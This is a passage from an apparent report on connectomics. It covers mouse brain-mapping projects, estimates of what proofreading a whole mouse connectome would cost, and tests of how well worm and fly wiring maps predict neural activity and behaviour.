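Both methods make two kinds of mistakes. Split errors break one neuron into pieces, which removes connections from the map, and merge errors join two neurons, which adds false ones. Mistakes add up because axons are long. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 4 kilometres of axon and 120,000 neurons, or about 33 millimetres of axon per neuron. A program that makes one mistake per millimetre would therefore make about 33 per neuron. Proofreaders inspect the traced shapes, cut false joins and reattach missing branches.

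### The MICrONS map

The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue comes from MICrONS, a project funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). More than 150 researchers worked on it for seven years and published the main results in April 2025. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* describes the procedure. A team at Baylor College of Medicine recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them, and a team at Princeton reconstructed the cells. The volume contains 120,000 neurons and more than 80,000 other cells.

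According to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*, the recordings cover almost 76,000 neurons over two hours. Datasets with both the wiring and the activity of the same cells are rare, and other researchers have since trained models on the recordings. But two hours of one mouse watching videos is a small sample of what its visual cortex does.

Only a small part of the map is reliable enough to follow a neuron from end to end. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1,500 comprehensively traced neurons, or just over 1 percent. Tracing them took years and more than a million manual corrections, about 700 per neuron.

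The errors differ between dendrites and axons. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, one of the MICrONS studies, reports that the automatically traced dendrites were mostly complete, although many had false pieces attached, while the axons needed both cleaning and extending. For most of the 523 million synapses in the map, then, researchers can identify the receiving neuron more reliably than the sending one. The team fully proofread the axons of 84 neurons by hand. For another 64, it extended only the branches that run from higher visual areas back to the primary visual cortex. It cleaned the dendrites of the other neurons with the automatic proofreading program described in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can therefore use a partly corrected map to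 answer a specific question, but a modeller simulating all 120,000 neurons cannot rely on most of the wiring.

The map has already revealed wiring rules that modellers could use. Inhibitory cells are selective about which excitatory cells they target. Some work together to suppress several kinds of cell, while others target one kind. The wiring rule of the 2026 rat model does not include such preferences, so modellers can use even a small map to correct a much larger simulation.

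### Projects beyond a cubic millimetre

A group led by Harvard began a five-year, $33 million project in September 2023 to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of mouse brain around the hippocampus. Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, says this is 2 to 3 percent of the brain and expects about 25 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would require about 1,000 petabytes (one exabyte). A later Google article, Marini's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* (2024), gives 20 to 30 petabytes for the whole brain, but that figure fits only the hippocampus project.

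The project lost much of its funding in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled federal grants to Harvard. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that these included two connectomics grants that had provided more than $4 million. Harvard and Princeton were already building microscopes for the work, and the researchers hoped for temporary funding from Harvard, which had offered to cover up to 80 percent of lost grants until June 2026. Find Trial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps*, last reviewed in June 2026, lists the main award as active. This is only weak evidence that funding has resumed, and the listing doesn't include how much of the hippocampus the team has imaged.

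The Allen Institute's *projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a similar project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with electron microscopes. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant record shows $5.6 million for the institute in 2024, towards a pipeline that could eventually handle a whole mouse brain. The grant runs until August 2028. Both projects are preparation for a whole-brain map, but neither has the budget to make one.

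### Expansion microscopy and barcodes

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects much closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace axons. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by making the tissue bigger. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel, attach its proteins to the gel and add water, which makes the gel swell. If the tissue expands evenly, everything inside it moves apart in proportion.

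*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik et al., 2025) introduced LICONN, a method that expands tissue about 16 times in each direction so that a light microscope can distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart. That was enough to trace all the cells in a piece of mouse cortex. As with electron microscopy, people still had to correct the automatic tracing by hand.

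LICONN's main advantage over electron microscopy is that it can show which proteins are at a synapse, as well as the synapse's shape. These proteins help determine how the synapse behaves. They survive the expansion, so researchers can add antibodies that stick to a particular protein and make it glow under a light microscope.

Expanding a mouse brain sixteen-fold in each dimension would multiply its volume by about 4,100, producing two litres of soft gel. Collins and colleagues warn that the gel can distort over long distances and tear during handling. In 2024 they knew of no high-throughput pipeline that used expansion to map connectomes.

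E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, adds barcodes to make tracing easier. Its method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 marker proteins.
2. Different viruses infect different neurons by chance, so each neuron fills with its own combination of proteins.
3. The researchers slice the tissue, expand it fivefold, and stain and photograph it seven times, with antibodies for up to six proteins each time.
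4. Software uses the combinations to decide where one neuron ends and the next begins. It also reconnects fragments with matching barcodes, even across a gap.

That last ability addresses the problem of missing slices, which greyscale images alone can't solve. Payne and colleagues also stained five synaptic proteins in the same tissue, which let them distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses.

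Eighteen markers can form 262,143 combinations, but many are very rare. Each marker appeared in about 20 percent of cells on average. If the markers appear independently, the chance that two random neurons match on any one marker is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68. The chance that they match on all 18 is 0.68<sup>18</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000. In a cubic millimetre with 120,000 neurons, each neuron would share its barcode with more than 100 others. The software can tolerate some duplicates because it also uses the brightness of each marker and compares only nearby fragments. But a whole brain will need more markers, or markers that each appear in closer to half the cells. If each appeared in exactly half, the chance of a match on all 18 would fall to 1 in 262,144.

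Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes Connectome-seq, which maps connections without tracing neurons. Each neuron makes its own RNA barcode and carries copies to its synapses. Researchers extract the synapses and sequence the pairs of barcodes in them to identify which neurons were connected. They have used it on more than 1,000 neurons in a pathway to the cerebellum. Sequencing is cheap, but extracting the synapses loses the neurons' shapes and the positions of synapses along their dendrites, both of which a multicompartment model needs.

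### The Wellcome estimate

The best-known cost estimate comes from the British research funder Wellcome, which published a plan for a mouse connectome in 2023. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Payne adapts the costs from the same plan:

- Imaging: $300 million over five years.
- Alignment and automatic tracing: $400 million a year for two years.
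- Proofreading: $7 to $21 billion.

These total $8.1 to $22.1 billion. The range is rough, since Payne's chart also gives a proofreading cost of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14 to $30 billion in total.

At 2,000 working hours a year, 100,000 person-years of proofreading is 200 million hours, or just under three hours for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. A cost of $7 to $21 billion for that work comes to $100 to $300 per neuron, or $35 to $105 an hour.

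Three hours per neuron would have been optimistic for MICrONS, because with about 700 corrections per neuron, a proofreader would have had to make one every 15 seconds. If each correction took a minute, proofreading a neuron would take nearly 12 hours, and proofreading a whole brain at the same hourly cost would cost roughly $29 to $86 billion. Payne and colleagues also conclude, based on the MICrONS experience, that the cost would be tens of billions of dollars.

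Multiplying the cost of proofreading a cortical neuron by the mouse brain's 70 million neurons is misleading, because 52 million of them are in the cerebellum. Most of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. If a neuron with a long, branching axon costs $400 to proofread, the total is $28 billion at that rate for every neuron, but $7.2 billion for only the 18 million outside the cerebellum. If better software cut the price to $80, the totals would be $5.6 billion and $1.4 billion. Proofreading granule cells would still cost something, since their axons are very thin and tightly packed, but nobody knows how much work it would take on a large scale.

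Estimates based on a small piece of brain may also understate the cost of proofreading a whole one. Many axons leave the MICrONS volume after less than a millimetre, and proofreaders don't have to follow them any further. In a whole brain, they would have to follow some axons from one end to the other.

### How much cheaper proofreading has become

The largest reported improvement comes from PATHFINDER, a tracing system that researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus introduced in 2025. It traces fragments of neurons, then proposes ways to join them and checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports a test on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. The error rate was about a tenth of the best previous system's, and the researchers calculated that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times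 faster than previously estimated.

A later result from the same group suggests a smaller gain. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) trained a generative model on 1,795 verified mouse axons and used it to make millions of artificial axon fragments, which experts could not tell from real ones. When these made up 10 percent of PATHFINDER's training data, errors fell by 4.4 percent. They say this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, proofreading the whole brain would take 157 / 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years. This is a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's estimate, compared with the earlier figure of 84-fold. The larger figure may be a best case, or the two calculations may start from different assumptions.

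Wellcome's figures imply a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Applying that cost to the later figures gives:

| Basis | Person-years | Proofreading cost | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | 100,000 | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |
| Google's 2026 saving, scaled up | 3,600 | $250–750 million | $4–11 |
| 84 times faster than Wellcome | 1,200 | $83–250 million | $1–4 |

If the later figures are right, proofreading is no longer much more expensive than imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues also judge that, with software of PATHFINDER's generation, proofreading costs about as much as acquiring the images, which makes it affordable to map every neuron in a cubic millimetre. They put the full cost of recent larval zebrafish maps at about $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome.

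The total cost falls much less than the cost of proofreading. If proofreading takes the 3,600 person-years that Google's figures imply, and everything else costs what Wellcome estimated, a mouse connectome would cost $1.4 to $1.9 billion, only 6 to 12 times less than the 2023 total. Faster imaging also matters more now, because a 30-fold saving on imaging would cut the new total by 16 to 21 percent, compared with 1 to 4 percent for the 2023 total.

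Other reported savings are difficult to combine with these. Collins and colleagues cite RoboEM, which corrected errors for a 400th of the cost of paying people to do it equally well. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a method that cut manual proofreading time by 33.4 percent. Multiplying such figures would produce an absurdly low cost, for several reasons:

- They measure different things. RoboEM's 400-fold saving compares the price of computing with wages, while PATHFINDER's tenfold gain is in errors per axon.
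- They start from different baselines. An improvement on 2023 software may fix the same errors as an improvement that somebody else measured against 2021 software. Similarly, a projection of $80 per neuron already assumes better software, so dividing it by 84 would count the same progress twice.
- Easy errors disappear first. The ones that remain are often in damaged or ambiguous tissue, where a person needs longer to decide.
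- Somebody has to find the errors. Even if a neuron has no mistakes left, a proofreader may have to look at it to know that.

Proofreading was still the slowest step in 2026. Januszewski and Rieger describe it as the most time-consuming part of the work, as do Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) in *ConnectomeBench2*. The second group collected 716,485 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps and trained a single model on them. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, September 2025) called manual annotation the current bottleneck and proposed automating more of it. If a team finished proofreading a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and published the hours it took, that would be better evidence than any of these projections.

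### E11 Bio's hundredfold saving

In December 2024, Payne predicted that PRISM could make a whole-brain connectome at least 100 times cheaper. He argued that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost and that barcodes could reduce it. But by the figures he cites, proofreading accounts for 86 to 95 percent. Eliminating it would still leave $1.1 billion for imaging and tracing, making the connectome only 7 to 20 times cheaper.

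A hundredfold saving therefore requires every step to get cheaper. Payne expects light microscopes to cut imaging costs tenfold, to $30 million, and more efficient software to cut tracing costs 10- to 100-fold, to between $8 million and $80 million. A hundredfold saving on the high estimate of $22.1 billion would bring the total to $221 million, leaving $111 million to $183 million for proofreading. That is $1.60 to $2.60 per neuron, compared with $300 in the estimate, so proofreading would have to become 115 to 190 times cheaper. The same saving on the low estimate would leave at most 60 cents per neuron, or nothing if tracing costs fell only tenfold.

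The evidence so far falls well short of this. In the 2025 pilot, barcodes increased the distance that software could trace a neuron without an error eightfold. About half of the improvement came from drawing better boundaries, a factor of four, and the rest from rejoining fragments. This is impressive for a first test, but it has important limits:

- The comparison was with tracing from greyscale light-microscope images of the same tissue, not with the best software for electron microscope images. PATHFINDER achieved a gain of similar size in error rate without barcodes.
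- It applies only to neurons that the viruses labelled. A complete connectome has to include the others.
- The voxels measured 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, about 13 times the volume that Collins and colleagues assume is needed to trace every cell in dense tissue.
- The pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres, or a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is more than 40,000 times as large.

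The pilot also did not measure how much proofreading time the barcodes save or what the whole process costs. Seven rounds of staining and imaging will offset some of the savings from cheaper microscopes.

PRISM could still help reach the target, because barcodes and better software may correct different errors. PATHFINDER checks whether a neuron's shape is plausible, while a barcode identifies fragments that belong together whatever their shape. Payne and colleagues suggest combining the two. If PATHFINDER's best case is right, proofreading already costs $1 to $4 per neuron, close to what a hundredfold reduction from the high estimate would give. But most of that saving comes from software for electron microscopy, so it is not evidence for E11 Bio's method.

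### What a complete map would still lack

Even a perfect wiring map would leave out much of what determines a neuron's behaviour. A standard electron microscope map contains little information about receptors, the molecules on the receiving side of a synapse that detect neurotransmitter. The same neurotransmitter can have a fast, brief effect through one type of receptor and a slow, lasting effect through another. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so modellers can estimate strength from size, but only roughly.

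The map also doesn't show ion channels. Two neurons with the same shape and the same inputs can respond very differently if one has channels that make it fire in bursts and the other has channels that quickly slow its firing. Modellers usually fill this gap by copying properties from similar cells, as was done in the rat cortex models. Expansion microscopy could replace some of these guesses with measurements, but only for the proteins a team chooses to stain. PRISM's pilot stained five proteins besides the barcodes, but there are hundreds of types of ion channel alone.

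Chemical modulation is harder still. The effects of dopamine and other neuromodulators depend on their concentrations, which vary with hunger, stress or sleep. Zanichelli and colleagues note that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of these chemical signals. The same wiring can produce different activity under different chemical conditions, so a modeller would also have to know which condition to simulate.

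To provide some of this missing information, Wellcome recommends recording the activity or labelling the molecules of many smaller pieces of mouse brain, and then mapping those pieces as well as a complete brain. Researchers could use the results to look for rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its appearance, and apply those rules to the rest of the brain.

For AI researchers, the most serious limitation of a connectome is that it records a single moment, because fixing the tissue kills it. The connectome contains the results of everything the animal has learned, but not the rules by which its synapses changed, and many different learning rules could have led to the same wiring. Comparing trained mice with untrained ones might narrow the possibilities. However, no two mice have identical wiring even before training, so researchers would need maps of several mice in each group to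 separate the effects of training from ordinary variation. That would be affordable only if later maps cost far less than the first. Payne thinks they could eventually cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps as little as $10 million.

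## Tests of whether a wiring map predicts activity and behaviour

Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, which has about 166,000, but not of the mouse. Models built from these two connectomes give the best indication of how useful a mouse connectome would be. In some fly circuits, wiring is enough to predict which neurons an input will activate. It predicts much less in the worm, although researchers have had that map for forty years.

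### The worm

OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it can't find food by smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back.

BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It moves its 96 simulated muscles and zigzags towards the source of a chemical, as a real worm does. The model has 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments, with 14 types of ion channel. Its builders checked only five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program, rather than the map, set the properties of the synapses, adjusting them until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those recorded in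 worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The connectome therefore determined which neurons could affect each other, but how they did so came from fitting. BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only this behaviour, whereas real worms also sleep, switch between exploring and staying put, and learn which smells mean food.

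Experiments on living worms test the wiring map more directly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the activity of the others with a microscope. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene expression to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

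Pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But across all pairs, the model's *R*² was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many directly connected neurons showed no reliable response to each other, while some pairs responded strongly where the model predicted almost nothing. The team then fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding new connections, and agreement improved but remained poor.

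A wiring map predicts signals imperfectly partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the wiring predicted signals somewhat better. Some neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them as a slow background influence.

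The worm may be an unusually hard case because many of its neurons don't spike and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Its wiring also varies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Randi and colleagues averaged their measurements over many animals, so no single worm's map could match them exactly. Even so, their result is strong evidence that a complete list of synapses can be a poor guide to what a nervous system does.

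Some modellers have ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks to predict the worm's recorded activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such effort, which pooled recordings from 284 worms and produced predictions that were useful for about 20 time steps, or roughly 14 seconds. Extending that to 180 steps would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

### Two fly models from 2024

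Tests in the fly have given better results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the adult brain with more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron has the same properties. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses adds 0.275 millivolts to the receiving neuron's input, or subtracts it if the sender's predicted neurotransmitter is inhibitory. The team tuned only that number, choosing a value at which sugar-sensing neurons activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reused the model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* and report that changing the number by 30 percent made little difference.

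The model's constants show how much input it takes to activate a neuron. The input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage has to rise 7 millivolts to reach the threshold. If *n* synapses each deliver *f* spikes a second, a silent neuron starts to fire when

$$0.275 \times 0.005 \times n f > 7, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n f > 5{,}100.$$

In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, a connection has only three synapses on average, so activating one silent neuron would take about 17 such connections from neurons firing 100 times a second. The model passes a signal on only where many synapses converge, which is also where the map is least likely to be wrong.

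Shiu and colleagues activated taste neurons in the model and correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, then confirmed this in living flies by activating the cells with light. Using the same model, they identified a small circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. In a statement reprinted in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, Eon Systems, where Shiu works, says the model predicts motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. But the study concentrated on feeding and grooming, so the figure doesn't apply to everything a fly does. Predicting which neurons become active is also easier than predicting when they fire.

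In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, using connections from the connectome. The model has about 45,000 neurons but only 734 adjustable parameters, because cells of the same type share them. The team used deep learning to adjust these parameters until the network could detect movement in videos, without training it on recordings of neural activity. The simulated neurons' activity agreed well with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In the model, as in real flies, T4 and T5 cells detected the direction of motion.

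This is some of the best evidence that a connectome can help predict activity, but the team also had to know what the circuit was for. Jakob Macke, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow but not which route it takes. Training the network to detect motion helped determine the route. Nobody can specify the task that precisely for most of the mouse cortex.

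### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Fly-like behaviour from a model is weak evidence about the wiring inside it. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the 302-neuron connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the body to randomly assigned sensory neurons in the worm's connectome, then trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically.

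According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton posted the study after Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Her team argues that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's network, because all the learning took place in the trained part. They don't report trying a random network, but the argument is convincing because a worm's brain can't contain instructions for walking on six legs.

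A better test is to shuffle the connections and see what the model loses. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, using models of the leg circuits from two male flies. Each shuffled version kept some features of the real network, such as the number of connections each neuron has. Every network received steady input through two neurons that make real flies walk forward. The team used the same search to choose the strength of that input and two other settings separately for each network.

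Many shuffled networks produced rhythms, and some were more rhythmic than the real ones, so rhythm alone is not evidence that a model has the right wiring. The real and shuffled networks differed in how they coordinated opposing muscles, which have to take turns to bend and straighten a leg. Guan and colleagues scored this alternation as the negative of the correlation between the activity of opposing groups of motor neurons, so perfect alternation scores 1. They counted a pair of groups only if both were clearly active.

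| | Real wiring | Best shuffled network |
|---|---|---|
| First fly | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Second fly | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The real networks alternate because neurons that excite one group of motor neurons usually inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell. When the team swapped inputs between opposing groups, alternation disappeared, even though each motor neuron still received almost the same amount of excitation and inhibition. Swapping inputs within a group had little effect. The wiring explains function here, although the scores are well below 1 and the model does not include legs.

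Minnick and colleagues tested more of the nervous system. They kept Shiu's settings and simulated 172,433 cells from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Beforehand, they chose 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour and wrote down what would count as success. Seven passed, including tests in which sugar activated the feeding motor neuron and bitter tastes suppressed it. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's synapses.

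In the simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump did not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, an electrical synapse also connects the two, but the map doesn't show it. Adding a substitute connection by hand fixed the problem. Some steering neurons also turned the simulated fly the wrong way. In a real fly, these neurons work partly by reducing activity on one side, but the simulated network was inactive without input, so there was no activity to reduce.

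The team then put the network in a simulated body and placed it in nine arenas with a total of 32 sources of odour.

| Version | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.5 |
| Random walk | 2.2 |

The network did less of the navigation than the impressive gap between real and shuffled wiring in the table suggests, because the researchers wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and multiplies the difference by a number that the mushroom body supplies, which is positive for approach and negative for avoidance. When the team removed the mushroom body and fixed this number at 0.7, the fly again reached every source in a smaller test arena, so a constant could replace the mushroom body in that task.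 Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

Results from flies may also overstate how well a wiring map would predict activity and behaviour in mice. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. A mouse map would include connections formed by learning, but more of the important information than in a fly would be in the strengths of individual synapses, which maps record poorly.

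### The flies that played video games

A connectome of the male fruit fly covers the brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced it almost a year before it became briefly famous in September 2026, when its publication in *Cell* brought it a much larger audience. Within days of that publication, programmers were using it to play Doom, Super Mario 64 and Minecraft.

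The Doom project, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, shows how these demonstrations work. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), software converts each frame of the game into brightness signals for 3,335 of the fly's visual neurons and colour signals for another 811. Activity spreads through the simulated network, and other software converts the response into steering, walking and shooting. When the player's character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this stimulation changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to one output neuron of the mushroom body.

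The connectome only spreads activity between input and output. Wormuth chose which neurons would control the game, and IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* stresses that these choices don't reproduce how a fly controls its body. Infobae reports that the character still failed to survive after thousands of rounds. Wormuth says there is no evidence that the network has learned, and an earlier version failed a test of simple conditioning, according to PlayGround.ru. He told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), that the fly had killed an enemy but had probably not learned that it needed to.

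More successful demonstrations tend to rely more on parts added to the connectome. A simulated fly appeared to play Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, but its developer acknowledged that he had trained it on one song and that it could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Mineault found that other projects had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or had changed its connections with backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks. He writes that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement.

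A developer could measure the connectome's contribution by repeating the training with shuffled connections. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to do this with artificial tasks. In one study, the male fly's wiring performed better than shuffled versions on two cognitive tasks. In another, fly wiring had no consistent advantage at hashing, which means compressing data into short codes. Evolved wiring may be a useful starting point for some AI systems, but there is still little evidence of a general benefit.

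### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

The most accurate models of activity in the mouse cortex don't use a connectome. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial network trained on recordings of about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice. The mice watched videos, including clips from action films, during about 900 minutes of recording. The network learned to predict the strength of each neuron's response from the video and measurements of the mouse's pupils and running speed.

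The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A neuron responds a little differently each time a mouse sees the same video, and they adjusted the correlation for these differences, since no model could predict them from the video alone. On this measure, their model was 25 to 46 percent better than the strongest earlier one.

In a harder test, the model also predicted responses to still images, moving dots and patterns of visual noise, although it had been trained only on natural videos. To model a new mouse, the team kept the shared core of the network and fitted only the remaining parts, which required much less recording than training a new model from scratch. They applied the model to the MICrONS mouse, whose visual cortex other teams had recorded and mapped. The numbers the model had learned for each neuron helped to predict the neuron's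 type, the shape of its dendrites and which cells it connected to.

Researchers call such a model a digital twin because they can run experiments on it before trying them on the animal. For example, they can show it millions of images and look for the one that excites a chosen neuron most. The units in the shared core don't correspond to particular neurons in the mouse, and the connections between them come from training rather than from a wiring map, so a researcher can't delete one inhibitory cell and see how its neighbours respond. The model also doesn't learn as the mouse does or control behaviour.

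The digital twin is a simulation in the strict sense, because it matches the system's outputs, but it is not an emulation. Its success shows that researchers can predict much of what these neurons do without knowing how the circuit does it. Such predictions are useful for studying vision, but they don't show engineers the method the cortex uses.

### Why wiring leaves activity undetermined

A small example shows how the same wiring can produce different activity. Suppose that two neurons inhibit each other, and each also receives a constant input *I*. Their firing rates, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, follow

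$$\tau \frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + [I - k r_2]_+, \qquad \tau \frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + [I - k r_1]_+,$$

where the brackets mean that a negative value counts as zero, and *k* is the number of synapses in each direction multiplied by the strength of each one. A connectome might show ten synapses each way. If each has a strength of 0.05, *k* is 0.5 and both neurons settle at two-thirds of *I*. If each has a strength of 0.2, *k* is 2, and the slightest difference between the neurons grows until one fires at the full rate and the other is silent. The pair has become a switch that remembers which neuron was ahead. A map that shows only the synapse counts can't distinguish between the two cases.

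Conversely, very different parameters can produce the same activity. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder modelled the circuit that drives rhythmic movements of a crustacean's stomach. They kept the wiring of three model neurons fixed and tried more than 20 million combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 of these, or 2 percent, produced a realistic rhythm. The same synapse could be many times stronger in one of these models than in another. Two models that match a recording equally well may therefore respond differently to a drug or an injury.

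Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), studied how many recordings are needed to remove this ambiguity. They used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain, then trained a "student" with the same connections but unknown properties for each neuron. A student trained only on the teacher's task often learned it, but with internal activity that differed from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the rest.

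The number of neurons that must be recorded depends mainly on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not the number of neurons in the network. If the activity of thousands of neurons mostly follows 20 patterns, recording a few dozen neurons may be enough. This works only because the student network has the right wiring. Without that constraint, many networks can match the recorded neurons but predict different activity for the rest. The result strongly supports combining wiring maps with recordings, and the method can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

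The mouse is harder for two reasons. The student and teacher obeyed the same equations, whereas any model of a mouse leaves out neuropeptides and much else. Activity in the mouse cortex also may not reduce to a small number of patterns. Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling of dimensionality with neuron number*, found that the number of reliable patterns kept growing as they recorded more neurons. If that holds for the whole brain, recording a few thousand neurons might not be enough.

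### The missing data on learning

To work out how synapses change during learning, researchers want to know the strength of each synapse before an experience, the activity on both sides of it during the experience, and its strength afterwards. A connectome is made from dead tissue, so it can supply only the strength afterwards.

Light microscopes can follow some synapses in a living mouse. In *Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors*, Graves, Roth and colleagues (2021) bred mice with glowing receptors and tracked hundreds of thousands of synapses over time. This is a big advance on earlier methods, but only a few millionths of the synapses in a mouse brain. The images also don't show which two neurons each synapse connects. No current method can follow the same synapses across a whole mammalian brain.

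Another problem is that data on slow learning will always be much scarcer than data on fast activity, even if microscopes improve. A two-hour recording contains 7.2 million milliseconds in which to observe how neurons respond to each other, but only two one-hour periods in which to observe a change that takes an hour.

Modellers usually have to add a learning rule by hand. Minnick and colleagues used a well-supported one from fly research, in which dopamine weakens recently active synapses in the mushroom body. They paired an odour with a simulated punishment, and the fly began to avoid the odour. But it avoided the odour almost as much when it was punished without the odour present, so it had not learned to associate the two.

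The learning rule was reasonable, but the activity it acted on was wrong. In a living fly, 5 to 10 percent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to a given odour. In the model, 68 percent did, and they kept firing after the odour had gone because a group of excitatory neurons kept activating each other. When the team reduced the strength of one class of these neurons' synapses to 15 percent, far fewer cells fired without an odour, and the simulated fly learned only when odour and punishment came together. The error had prevented proper learning but barely affected navigation. A mouse model with frozen weights could contain many such errors that nobody would notice until they added plasticity.

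### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

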